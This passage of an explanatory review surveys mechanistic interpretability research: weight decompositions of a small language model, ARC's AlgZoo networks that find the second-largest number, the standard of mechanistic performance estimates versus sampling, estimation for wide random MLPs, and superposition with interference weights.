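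They applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained in the ordinary way on general text. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, many of which had roles that people could describe. In the attention layers, single parts typically spanned several heads, so examining one head at a time would have shown only a piece of each part. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also edited some of the weights by hand and changed the model's predictions about emotions as they intended.

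*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) interprets each such part as reading a particular pattern from a layer's input and writing another to its output, with a separate function determining for each token whether the part matters.

This line of work most directly answers the objection about sparse training, because it explains the weights of an ordinary model instead of replacing them. But unlike the toy networks, a language model has no known list of mechanisms to compare the parts with. Two results suggest that the parts are real. The model still works when an adversary switches off the supposedly irrelevant ones, and editing the weights has the predicted effects. Both tests are demanding, but a different set of parts might also pass them.

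## 2026: small networks that still resist explanation

Wide networks can spread a simple computation over hundreds of neurons. Researchers could instead study small networks, which often fail to learn their task but sometimes succeed if trained from enough random starts. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) suggests that even these can be very hard to explain. The centre, a nonprofit research group, trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters on simple tasks. The largest one its researchers think they more or less understand has 32 parameters.

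### Finding the second-largest number

The researchers spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. These networks are recurrent, like the ones that learned running parity. At each step, every hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the new number and all the hidden values from the previous step, and applies ReLU. The networks have no biases. After the last number, the output weights turn the hidden values into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

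In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The researchers wrote down a network with two hidden neurons, p and q, that always finds it. When the network reads a number x, the neurons change as follows:

new p = relu(x − p + q)

new q = relu(−x + p − q)

At the end, the first position scores p − q and the second scores q − p. The table shows what happens on the list 0.3, 1.2.

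| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| after 0.3 | relu(0.3) = 0.3 | relu(−0.3) = 0 |
| after 1.2 | relu(1.2 − 0.3) = 0.9 | relu(−1.2 + 0.3) = 0 |

The scores are 0.9 and −0.9, so the network correctly picks the first position. For any list a, b, the scores are b − a and a − b.

The trained network of this size has 10 weights, with the same pattern of signs but less tidy values. When the two numbers are close, it compares a multiple of one with almost the same multiple of the other. The multiples differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network can get the order wrong only when the numbers are within about 0.05% of each other. On numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, it gets about one list in 13,000 wrong.

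### An explanation has to give a number

The Alignment Research Center sets an unusual standard for explaining a trained network. The explanation must produce an estimate of how well the network performs, and the estimate must be "mechanistic", meaning derived from the weights and not from testing the network on examples. The argument about the two multiples meets this standard, and it takes only a handful of operations, while measuring such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of lists.

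The researchers judge an estimate by comparing its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. This is a demanding comparison for a small network, because sampling takes so little computation. Their network with 432 weights needs about 2,900 multiplications to process a list of ten numbers, so running it on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, and the result typically gives the network's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. A method also has to do well on average over many versions of the network, for instance with noise added to the weights. Otherwise, a lucky guess of 95% could succeed.

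Their stricter test counts surprise in bits. A fact that had an even chance of being false carries one bit, and a fact that had one chance in 2,048 of being true carries 11. For the network with 10 weights, the explanation relies on these facts:

- the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size (14 bits)
- which of two multiples is larger in each of four cases (4 bits)
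- the near-equality of the multiples in two further cases (22 bits)

The total surprise is 40 bits. The researchers count a network as fully understood if the surprise is no greater than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training needed to produce it. They think 40 bits plausibly meets this condition, since training probably had to make those multiples nearly equal, but they did not measure the amount of selection.

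This test rules out explanations that just list cases. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, and each case adds surprise. At the usual 32 bits per weight, a network with 432 weights takes up 13,824 bits. An explanation that listed a million cases, with one bit of surprise each, would have a million bits of surprise, far more than the weights.

The network with 32 weights has four hidden neurons and is 98.5% accurate on lists of three. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to reduce the number of cases. Their estimates roughly matched the results of sampling, though they are less sure that they fully understand this network. The analysis also let them build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

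### Five neurons out of sixteen

The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden neurons and is 95.3% accurate on lists of ten, where guessing would give 10%. Checking cases is no longer practical, so the researchers looked for groups of neurons that receive little from the rest of the network. After rescaling, four neurons approximately follow these rules:

new h₂ = relu(h₂ + h₄)

new h₄ = relu(x − h₂ − h₄)

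new h₆ = relu(h₂ − x)

new h₇ = relu(h₂ + h₄ − x)

The table traces them on a list that starts 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4.

| After reading | h₂ | h₄ | h₆ | h₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the newest one (or 0 if they were all negative), and neuron 4 holds how much the newest number exceeds it. Neuron 7 measures how far the newest number falls below the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the second-newest number, so in the last row it leaves out 0.9 and compares 0.4 with 0.5.

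Neuron 6 thus provides a "leave-one-out maximum", the largest number in the list when one position is ignored. This is the second-largest number if the ignored position holds the largest, and the largest number otherwise. A fifth neuron, number 1, combines the other four to ignore the third-newest number. The researchers extended this pattern to all ten positions and built by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate.

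The researchers could not explain the trained network in the same way. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and they could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The rules above are also only approximate, and their errors matter more for neurons that build on several others. The researchers therefore have no good estimate of the network's accuracy. They would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major breakthrough, and have posed finding one as an open challenge.

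### What readers found

At least two readers took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula for neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 that uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. It accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these neurons' inputs from the previous step, though only about 95% in some subsets. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, had not examined ten of the other neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

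Martin Keane reported that removing almost any neuron greatly lowered accuracy, and concluded that the network uses all of them. In the XOR network with fifty copies of each neuron, by contrast, no single ablation matters. Ablating one neuron at a time fails to isolate a small circuit in either network.

He also found that the network became 100% accurate when he set every number except the two largest to zero, so the smaller numbers seem to cause the errors by disturbing the computation. In his account, the hidden values follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the final angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from lists where the second-largest does.

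Keane began by working out which neurons are on at each step. Once those are known, every step is linear and the steps combine into a single matrix, which is much easier to analyse. Another commenter asked whether Keane could use this to estimate accuracy, deducing from the weights which neurons are on instead of observing them.

### Whether this asks too much

An explanation can be useful even if it does not give an accurate estimate of performance. For example, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from their bracket-counting circuit that a model would fail on long nested lists, but they did not deduce how often it would fail.

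The centre's standard also does not measure whether people can understand a network. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) say in *Competing with sampling* that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it. They contrast this with most interpretability research, which aims for partial human understanding. A network could therefore fail the centre's test even though people understand it fairly well.

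Some networks may also have no short description. In an earlier challenge, Stephen Casper asked people to recover the secret rule by which a small transformer labelled its inputs. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, the solvers did not find code for the rule but made a strong case that finding it would be intractable, and Casper marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk.

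The best argument for the standard concerns failures too rare to observe. Neyman and colleagues give the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. Asking for a number also exposes gaps in an explanation. The account of the five neurons doesn't predict that the network is right 95.3% of the time, even though it sounds convincing.

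However, a method can outperform random sampling without looking at how the network works. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) note in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that some methods do so by choosing their examples more evenly. They also acknowledge that "mechanistic" still has only an informal definition. They had hoped to base a formal one on the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do strictly better than sampling, but in December 2026 they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. The weaker principle behind the standard, that such an estimate can always do at least as well as sampling, has been neither proved nor refuted.

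The researchers had not explained most of the 432-weight network's 16 neurons by any ordinary definition of an explanation, so much of the difficulty does not depend on which standard is used. Keane's progress suggests that further work could explain more of the neurons.

### Estimates are easier for wide networks

The centre has since made more progress on much larger networks that have not been trained. In the simplest case, a neuron has input weights 3 and 4, no bias, and two independent standard normal inputs. Its weighted sum is then normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so we can calculate its average value after ReLU without running it: 5/√(2π), or about 2. The inputs to the next layer are not normal, but each neuron there adds up many small random contributions, so its weighted sum is nearly normal. The approximation improves as the network gets wider.

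The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) builds on this idea by also tracking the main departures from a normal distribution. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its best estimates were more accurate than sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same error.

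Depth is a problem for these methods. In the first phase of a public contest on random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One contestant, jamesrahenry, compared formulas with sampling on networks of various widths and depths. Formulas did better up to a depth of about 24 layers in networks with 64 neurons per layer, and were still better past 48 layers in networks with 1,024.

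*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the May results, lists narrow, very deep and trained networks as open problems. The AlgZoo network is narrow and trained, and its ten steps act like ten layers that share their weights. Training can make specific departures from a normal distribution important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes the hope of detecting such structure as training adds it and passing it to the estimator. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

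### Twenty-two neurons and sixteen

The hand-built network for lists of ten has 22 neurons. The trained one has 16, too few to contain the readable solution. In most of the earlier experiments, by contrast, the network had many more neurons than a known solution required.

The comparison has limits because nobody has shown that 22 neurons is the minimum. There may be a neat solution with 16, especially if it only has to be 95% accurate. But the trained network probably has to use its neurons for several purposes at once, which can make it hard to interpret, as in superposition.

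Suppose a network has to pass five features through a layer that holds only two numbers. It can represent the features as directions in the plane, 72° apart, and read each feature by measuring how far the activity extends in its direction. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the reading is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying ReLU sets the false readings to zero and reduces the true one to 0.69.

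This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If the first and third are both active, the value for each is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so both outputs are zero. The second feature lies between them and has an output of 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, although it isn't active.

Superposition also complicates the connections. The five features have 25 effective weights between input and output, but only the five that link each feature to itself are useful. The other 20 are side effects of the shared space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, calls these interference weights and describes them as essentially noise, because they raise the loss or at least don't lower it. With 100 features, there would be 10,000 effective weights, but the task would need only 100.

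In simple cases, training a second network from a different random start helps to distinguish useful weights from interference weights, because only the useful weights are similar in both networks. Olah and colleagues also built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 numbers, in which the useful weights varied in size. Some were no larger than the interference weights, so discarding small weights would have removed useful ones too.

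Removing each weight in turn and measuring the loss would be more reliable, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have 10¹⁴ effective weights. Rules that need less compute, such as ranking weights by their average effect, looked promising in the toy networks.

Olah and colleagues suspect that interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than how it handles one input. They ask readers to treat all these claims with low confidence. They are also not fully convinced that safety researchers can ignore interference weights, because these are real connections and might contribute to errors on deliberately misleading inputs.

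Too few neurons thus cause a different problem from too many. Someone who finds copies of a neuron in a wide network can merge them, but merging does not help when one neuron has several roles. Separating the roles usually takes more neurons, as when Kong and colleagues split each neuron's inputs between two new neurons. In the same design, the hand-built network for lists of ten would have 726 weights, compared with the trained network's 432, yet it is much easier to understand.

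Mixed neurons can also arise by chance in a network with plenty of space, though, as the work on incidental polysemanticity showed. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes another possible cause: features can lie along directions that don't match individual neurons. If two neurons hold a + b and a − b, each responds to both features, but half their sum is exactly a and half their difference is exactly b. The spiral that Keane found might be partly an example of this.

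Some researchers doubt that superposition is the usual cause of mixed neurons. *I Can See Everything* (thezvi, October 2026) quotes Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence. For example, a neuron in an image classifier that seemed to respond to both cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape. From preliminary audits of a 32-billion-parameter language model, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses serve one main function.

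Reactions to these claims were mixed, and a neuron with one function can still be part of a circuit that nobody understands. But Cammarata also reports that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If this is right, adding neurons can make each one easier to interpret, even if superposition is not the reason. Training a network with at least 22 neurons on AlgZoo's task would take little compute and would test this where a readable solution is already known.
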